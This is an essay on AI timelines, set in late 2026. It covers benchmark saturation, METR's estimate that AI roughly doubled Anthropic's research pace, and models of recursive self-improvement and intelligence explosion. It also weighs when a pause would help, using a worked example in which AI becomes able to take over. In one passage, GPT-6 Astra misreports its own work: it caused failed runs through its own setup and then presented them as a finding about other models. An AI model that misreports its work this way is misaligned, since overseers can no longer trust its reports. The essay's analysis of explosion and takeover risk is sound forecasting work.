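AI systems have gone from weak to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another. Ord told Wiblin that we can't infer from this how many benchmarks remain. There might be one or ten more layers of ability to master.

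The results since that July interview are impressive. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 100% on ExploitBench and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Frontier models had scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Scores depend on how the test is set up, though, since the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup.

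When AI saturates one test, a harder one often already exists. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's tests on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Six months earlier the best models could barely finish the game, but by October they were winning more than nine in ten runs at its base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model wins 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. A similar jump over the next six months would close that gap. It would still be unclear whether skill at the game is close to the skills that matter for AI research.

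Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, partly because individual tests stop being informative once models saturate them. The evidence for acceleration is clearest on this index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a five-point gain should take a little over four months. Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Astra.

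A gap of a few points on this scale is not very reliable, however. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart's scores for the same two models were 169 and 166. Astra's three-point revision is more than half the size of the jump to Fable 5.2. The new record is good evidence that progress has not slowed, but weaker evidence that it has permanently sped up.

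Nobody knows, either, what score on the index would correspond to fully automated AI research. The AI Futures Project had the same difficulty with its preferred measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The group wanted to know when companies would have an automated coder, an AI they would keep even if it meant losing all their human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

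Forecasts can shift substantially when forecasters change their minds about what capability is required. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought necessary, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months. New data also showed the horizon growing faster than he had thought. But the six months came from a change of opinion about how capable the system must be, and a sceptic could just as easily raise the requirement.

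### AI in the place of Epoch's staff

One way to deal with the lack of a clear endpoint is to test AI on somebody's actual work. In October, Epoch did this with its own work, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

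Epoch graded the AI models' work against a list of what it would expect from an employee, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have satisfied the easier items on the list. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

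The models' mistakes were often errors of judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was evaluating so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

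Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index is a poor guide to which of them could do Epoch's work. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by humans. An automated AI researcher would need to overcome all of these weaknesses.

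The best models still fail at ordinary office work. But if Epoch kept the tasks and the grading the same, the best average score rose by 17 points between two rounds published within a month of each other. The test also understates progress because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first try, so a job that AI has mastered no longer raises the score. Real employees also get feedback and a second attempt. Eleven tasks at one organisation are too few to predict when AI will match skilled staff, but the results make it hard to believe that models which saturate benchmarks already do.

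### Tasks with answers that a machine can check

Ord attributes this unevenness to how models are trained. Models improved so much at mathematics and coding because, during training, they could attempt a problem many times, check each answer, and reinforce whatever worked. Most skills can't be checked this way. For example, an AI learning to run a café profitably by this method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

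Differences between models are only weak evidence for this explanation. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Software can often be checked by machine too, so the gap probably reflects what each company chose to train for.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the rate at 15.8% by the middle of 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the earlier rise came from better scaffolding, the software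 around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. But a sixteenfold increase in about a year, on work that people have to judge, is hard to explain if progress depends on automatic checking. Ord's argument may be better at explaining which skills improve first than at predicting how long the others will take.

Most of the projects still fail, and people who study AI describe the remaining gaps differently. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He notes that most jobs fall outside this definition because computer work is only part of them. Lambert (2026) is less impressed in *Where I stand on RSI*. He thinks current techniques solve problems people know how to state but don't magically generalise to unfamiliar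 and harder ones, except in mathematics. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic published the 41.3% figure.

### Money, chips and data

Frontier companies have made much of their progress by using far more computing power each year. Ord told Wiblin that early growth came partly from spending more money and partly from diverting existing chip factories to AI. Neither can go on indefinitely, because AI can't use more chips than the world makes, and new factories take years to build. Human-written text is also limited, and each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what companies have already collected.

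Limits on chips have not yet visibly slowed the growth of AI computing capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that all four sources of improvement he identified in March 2025 are still working: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and better scaffolding.

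But it's easy to see why Ord expects the growth to end. Five more years at 2.5 times a year would make the quarterly additions almost 100 times what they are now. Even if each unit of computing power became four times cheaper, spending would have to rise about 25-fold. Growth like that could last through 2027 and still stop well before 2031. The limit on inputs therefore gives little reason to dismiss forecasts for the next year or two, but much more reason to think that AI may take a good deal longer to transform the world if it hasn't done so by the early 2030s. This is partly why the distributions have long tails.

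Lambert also describes a financial constraint that could apply sooner. Investors will examine the leading companies' economics more closely as they prepare to go public, and he doubts that the companies can keep devoting the same fraction of their growing computing power to internal research.

The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 might be an early sign of such pressure. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion in value. Linford (2026), in *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout*, connects the drop to the midterm elections, in which voters passed about 38 of 44 proposed limits on AI data centres. The drop is very weak evidence about timelines. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can fall because they foresee stronger competition or thinner profits, even while computing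 power grows as planned. Nor does the drop cancel chips that companies have already ordered. If share prices stayed low, raising money by borrowing or selling shares would become more expensive, and data centres planned for 2028 or later might be smaller or come later. The drop has almost no bearing on what existing data centres can do in 2027.

The memory-chip shortage is a little more informative, because it concerns a physical input. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December, the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. It expects average smartphone prices to rise about 29% in 2026. AI companies have been outbidding phone makers for memory, which is the kind of diversion that Ord says must run out. If AI's share is already close to half, it can only double once more. At the recent rate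 of growth, and with no new factories or savings on memory, that would take nine months. However, manufacturers respond to high prices by expanding, and engineers find ways to use less of scarce inputs. The shortage also shows how much buyers are willing to pay, which suggests that the boom isn't fading.

### Experience and new ideas

Ord guesses that a superintelligent AI could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs, depending on the job. He compares it to an exceptionally bright graduate, who might have more raw ability than anyone at the firm but would still start in a junior role. Running Apple, for example, takes knowledge of the company's culture and of crises and business cycles that may come once a decade. Many copies of an AI could pool what they learn, and simulations might help, but the copies can't experience events that haven't happened yet.

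Epoch's staff tasks partly fit this argument, since the models had the context of a new employee and made some of the same mistakes. But the argument applies much less to AI research than to running a large company. Many experiments on AI models finish in hours or weeks, so an AI working on them can gather experience quickly. If so, the need for experience would delay the economic transformation much more than automated research. Since automated research is what could start an intelligence explosion, the argument gives little reason to begin a slowdown later.

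AI may also need ideas nobody has had yet. Ord thinks a lot depends on whether progress comes mostly from hill climbing, meaning many small, measurable improvements, or from rare insights such as connectionism, the idea of building minds from networks of simple units. In July he said that AI had not shown the level of creativity behind such insights. He suggested that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, the reason may be that a conceptual breakthrough is missing.

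Since then AI has proved some very hard theorems. Quanta Magazine reported that in November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, settling a central problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Such proofs seem to contain new ideas, but people had already posed the question, and a computer could check the answer. In Ord's examples, somebody invents the concept that makes a question worth asking. The research tasks in Hong's test are closer to that, and on those tasks the models mostly reused existing ideas.

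Researchers disagree about how soon AI will greatly speed up AI research. Lambert had an AI model summarise the predictions that John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill made on a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel. According to the summary, O'Neill expects that within about one or two years, AI will be able to do ordinary white-collar work remotely for a month. He thinks making AI researchers ten times as productive will take 5 to 10 years, because the bottleneck is absorbing information and deciding which experiment to run next. Schulman expects the same gain in about two years. So on O'Neill's forecast, AI could take over much office work years before it transforms research, while Schulman expects the two about a year apart.

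No result from late 2026 can settle whether AI development needs an idea that no one has had yet. A stall in progress despite more computing power would suggest that it does, but progress has not stalled so far.

### The forecasters who moved earlier

In August the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines only slightly. In November it shortened them sharply, mainly because METR reported that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from that report a degree of acceleration that had less than a 4% chance in even the boldest of the group's August forecasts.

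They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. A straight-line projection of research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth doing, gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. Projecting how much of Anthropic's work is automated gave late 2027, and projecting how much faster staff said AI made them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, the median arrival date was February 2027.

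This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the methods depend heavily on recent information from inside Anthropic, including employees' reports of their own productivity. If that information exaggerates the effect of AI, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

Other forecasters also have short timelines, but for different milestones. In 2025, Patel's median forecast was 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone, so Patel's timeline has shortened by more than the two years between those dates. On 25 November, according to Digg, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of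 cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a much lower bar than outperforming the best researchers.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as a human does | Median 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
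| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Schulman | By September 2026 | AI better than top experts at all computer-based work | 3–4 years |
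| O'Neill | By September 2026 | AI better than top experts at all computer-based work | 5–10 years |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ngo | By September 2026 | Superintelligence | Not within 8 years |

Two of these rows are similar enough to compare directly. Early in the year, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly everything before January 2029. By November, even the most cautious member of his group gave a 35% chance of a similar milestone before January 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

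Mowshowitz thinks the shift is in the right direction but that some people are overdoing it. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He says many forecasters should have changed their dates months earlier, because the companies had already been describing their own acceleration. He also points out that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates greatly change when it reaches a given level. This helps explain why careful people can move their dates by a year or more after one report.

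### What surveys and track records can show

Ord cites surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Over five years, the average expected time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5. A consensus that moves this fast can't have been very reliable, and today's may not be either. The wide ranges in the forecasts are more reliable than the averages. In Epoch's 2023 collection of the leading estimates for transformative AI, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

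In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. By early 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier. The three probability distributions had always overlapped considerably despite very different medians, and Ord suggests that mixing them together is a reasonable approach. A tally of opinions from November 2026 is less useful, because so many people had just read the same METR report.

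Ngo distrusts the recent shift because of the safety community's record. In a comment that Lambert quotes, he predicts that the people now preparing for an intelligence explosion within a few years will again turn out to be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". He thinks the community has understood how important AI would be better than almost anyone else, but has expected the decisive events too soon. Lambert similarly recalls that the main risks people warned about in the safety debates of 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. He also thinks the competitive culture around the San Francisco companies amplifies every worry about AI.

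In his review of the past 18 months, by contrast, Todd found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected their predictions for the next six months to come true within 6 to 18 months would have done well.

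Ngo and Todd can both be right, because they are assessing different things. Todd looked at forecasts of capabilities over a year or two, which people can check. Ngo is talking about the step from impressive capabilities to superintelligence, which nobody has yet observed. Todd's result makes it risky to assume that the dates in today's forecasts are too early, but it provides little evidence about how far beyond current capabilities superintelligence lies.

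Todd's correction for company leaders' predictions assumes that events may take up to three times as long as predicted. Applied to a forecast of December 2027 made in November 2026, it gives a range from December 2027 to the spring of 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecasters aren't company leaders, and a rule drawn from six-month predictions may not carry over to longer ones. But Ngo expects no superintelligence for more than four years after even the late end of that range.

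Ngo thinks AI will still advance so fast in those years that it will feel as though the people with short timelines had been right. In that case, criminals and governments would have very capable AI for most of a decade before anyone built superintelligence. A pause in 2027 would then do little about superintelligence itself, and its value in the meantime would depend on whether people used the time to build defences against the systems they already had.

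## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Whether superintelligence is one year away or ten depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and on whether that effect keeps growing. For a long time, nearly all the evidence came from AI companies' own statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, provided much better evidence and led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is fairly good evidence of a current speed-up, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will feed on itself, and the case for an early pause depends heavily on that second question.

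### Two years of progress in one

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

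The central figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The statement that Anthropic made two years of progress in one restates this ratio, rounded up.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analysing the scores. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges the acceleration to be "around twice" but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

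AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower finding concerns scores on well-specified tasks, and METR considers their link to broader abilities uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration since then are redacted. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. If the 80% refers to the extra progress, AI accounts for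 about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing all of it might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

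There are reasons both to trust METR's judgement and to question it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were at least not confirming what they already believed. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic while in talks about a role. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

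Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

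The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed that point, while Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A measurement that might be 1.5 or 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether progress has reached exactly 2, so a company will probably act late if it waits for proof, but may slow down unnecessarily if it acts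 on the first plausible sign.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

A doubling like this has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. That was roughly when companies began to produce reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also suddenly doubled and then stayed roughly constant. Coding agents were too weak to explain the first acceleration, and nostalgebraist suggests that the second may come from the same improvement in training, which reached Anthropic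 later.

The catch-up explanation fits some of METR's results fairly well. If part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, adding other companies' models to the analysis should shrink it, and it does, from 1.9 to 1.4. METR also accepts that something other than AI contributed in late 2025. Evidence of why progress is still fast a year later would help distinguish the two explanations, but most of it is redacted.

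*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's scores, raises the possibility that the model used more compute than Anthropic's earlier trend would imply. If so, the jump might be temporary, with later models returning to a slower pace. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this. So are the scores of unreleased internal models, which continue along the steeper line, though Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos also fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. It seems likely that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 is about as plausible as a factor of two, and the public evidence doesn't show how much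 of the speedup is due to AI.

### Why the share of code is not research speed

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. Anthropic's engineers also merge about eight times as much code as before 2025, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

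Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI does 80% of the coding without supervision, the same work takes 60% of the time, so the researcher is about 1.7 times as fast. If AI does all the coding, the researcher is twice as fast. Time spent supervising the AI would reduce both gains, and the researcher would still have to wait for experiments, which need chips.

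Kwa (2026), in a METR note that gives only his own view, estimates how much eight times as much code might raise research productivity. In the simplest version of his model, research output equals code output raised to the power β, multiplied by all other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. If β is one half and the other work is unchanged, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. The gain is more than twofold because researchers in this model change what they work on. They use code that is now easy to produce to run analyses that would not have been worth the effort before, which partly makes up for the limited amount of other work.

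The result depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, and more on the quality of the code. In a trial from early 2025, programmers wrote longer code for similar tasks when they could use AI, perhaps 1.83 times as long. If that holds at Anthropic, true code output has risen by a factor of about 4.4, and researchers are only about twice as productive. Some of the remaining code may also be unnecessary. Kwa settles on a productivity multiplier of about 2.5.

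Research also depends on compute, so it speeds up less than researchers do. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is researcher speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. By this rule, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research 1.77 times as fast if compute stays the same. An eightfold increase in code may therefore make research less than twice as fast.

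Cotra works backward from METR's doubling to estimate how much faster researchers are working. AI capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms. Training compute did not grow any faster, so Cotra attributes the whole acceleration to better algorithms, which must be arriving about two to three times as fast as before. New algorithms depend on researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working at the square of that speed, or four to nine times as fast. They have also been using up the easier ideas more quickly, which brings Cotra to a rough estimate of tenfold. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, which would be worth far more than hiring nine more people for each one. Staff at Anthropic informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

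The tenfold figure is much higher than Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa's is for an earlier quarter and assumes that AI helped only with coding. But much of the difference comes from the assumed speedup in overall progress. If overall progress has sped up by 1.4 times, as METR estimates for all developers, Cotra's first two steps imply that researchers are about three times as fast, which is close to Kwa's figure. The tenfold figure depends on overall progress having doubled in speed, and on AI having caused nearly all of that increase.

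### The feedback condition

None of these figures shows whether AI research will keep accelerating. A simple equation makes the question clearer. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and suppose it grows as

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*k*

where *c* sets the initial pace and *k* is the strength of the feedback. If *k* is 1, capability grows exponentially: each doubling takes as long as the last. If *k* is below 1, capability still rises, but each doubling takes longer. If *k* is above 1, doublings come ever faster, and the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects capability to be infinite, so a real process would have to depart from the equation before then. It could still climb a long way first.

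The table starts with *A* = 1 and *c* = 1 a year.

| Years | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

A modest difference in *k* changes the improvement after four years from 19-fold to 3,125-fold, but after one year the range is only 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. METR's data on the faster period cover about a year, and its estimates of the acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. These estimates are too imprecise to distinguish between the three columns.

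Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains where the exponent *k* comes from in recent economic models. In these models, two things slow research. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The parameter λ measures this effect, and is 1 if there is no duplication and lower if there is. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, at a rate β (a different β from Kwa's). If AI does the research, doubling the efficiency of AI software, *A*, doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The exponent is then *k* = 1 + λ − β, so progress runs away if λ is greater than β, meaning that extra researchers help more than the exhaustion of easy ideas hurts.

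Strictly, this describes AI getting cheaper to run rather than more intelligent, and Ord calls it a labour explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more useful.

### Scarce compute and slow experiments

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics often ask whether AI could improve computer chips fast enough to drive an explosion. An explosion may not require better chips, because better software could make AI far more capable on existing ones. However, researchers also need chips to test software, and a limited supply can prevent an explosion. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, values chosen only for illustration, *k* is 1.2 and progress runs away. If compute for experiments also has the weight of 0.45 from Greenblatt's rule and the supply of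 chips is fixed, the gain from extra AI researchers shrinks to 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and *k* falls to 0.84, which means progress slows in relative terms.

In reality the number of chips isn't fixed. Kwa writes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself would multiply research input by about 1.6 each year. With this growth, progress can stay exponential even if *k* is below 1, for as long as new chips keep coming. An observer would see rapid progress whether or not *k* is below 1, and could tell the two cases apart only if the supply of chips stopped growing.

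Ord's main addition is the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helped to build. If an important training run takes two months, however clever the researchers are, then capability can change only a limited number of times a year. The gains per round might grow, and progress might be faster than any exponential, but capability can't reach infinity by a fixed date, as it does in the last column of the table, unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord also shows that, even without this limit, some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity by a fixed date. For example, if d*A*/d*t* is *A* log *A*, capability grows as a double exponential.

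Ord's result, which is sometimes counted as support for the sceptics, makes the most extreme outcome less likely. But it gives little reason to be less concerned about an explosion in the ordinary sense. A process that multiplied capability by a thousand before being limited by the length of a training run would still do most of the damage people worry about.

There is little direct evidence on the value of *k*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, September 2026) breaks the loop into links and examines how much each responds to the one before, for example how much extra research a given improvement in AI produces. The loop's strength depends on the product of these responses, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. A rough calculation with existing data suggested that such loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.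 Wu also lists the quantities that companies could measure and publish to improve the estimate.

METR's doubling does not supply the missing number, partly because an index has no natural unit, so a steeper line on it can't be converted directly into an exponent. AI has also only recently gone from doing very little of Anthropic's research to doing a lot. That change could double the pace once even if *k* were well below 1, just as switching from typewriters to computers makes an office faster once but doesn't keep making it faster.

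### The sceptics and the replies to them

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. In terms of the equation, Naam thinks β is large. The article, written in September, also argues that nobody could see signs of acceleration. That point no longer holds if METR is right about Anthropic. METR's finding would not refute the rest of the argument, because a weak loop could also produce a single doubling.

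Still, a gap of five to ten times is reassuring only if the feedback loop strengthens slowly. Wu thinks it is strengthening. Cotra argues that as models improve, they will speed up researchers more and more, and that a naive extrapolation of this compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. One difficulty in Cotra's account is that ideas get harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate, and has to grow even faster for progress to compound. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports Cotra's argument a little, although the details are redacted.

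In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) questions whether AI self-improvement is a self-reinforcing loop. Explosive progress would require that models can build better models, that each round brings larger gains than the last, and that friction does not build up. Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to development, but expects friction to break these assumptions and progress to look closer to a straight line in hindsight. AI agents do well at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas good researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. Adding agents also leads to more repeated work, which in Ord's terms means a low λ.

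Lambert wrote this in March, before METR reported that the line had become steeper. Two straight lines with a bend between them, as nostalgebraist describes, would be consistent with what Lambert expected. A second bend at the same company, with no new training method to explain it, would be much harder to reconcile with his view.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that AI's success at coding, where a machine can check the answer, does not necessarily carry over to the rest of research. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents could handle the engineering but did badly at almost everything else. In particular,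 they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

This is good evidence that AI could not run AI research alone in the summer of 2026. METR also reported that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The reply to Salvaggio is that people can choose the direction while AI does the rest much faster. That may be enough for a doubling, but it may not be enough for an explosion, because the humans would eventually slow the research down. The agents' poor judgement is a reason to doubt that *k* exceeds 1 today. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because AI's performance on other tasks has changed greatly within six months.

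### Restraint when feedback is strong or weak

Suppose that in the worked example, AI alarms governments when *A* reaches 100 and becomes able to take over when *A* reaches 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes about nine months if *k* is 1.2 and more than seven years if *k* is 0.8. If governments began talks at the first alarm, seven years would give them time for several rounds of rules, and they could correct mistakes as they learned. With nine months, they would have to agree on a stop, build ways to verify it and enforce it in less time than the opening sessions of most treaty negotiations take.

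Strong feedback also concentrates the danger at the end. In the example, capability grows about 100-fold over the first three years and another 32-fold in the fourth, so a month of delay in the fourth year postpones far larger gains than a month in the first. A late pause would therefore be the most valuable, if anyone could still arrange it. Outsiders may also get less warning than the example allows, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

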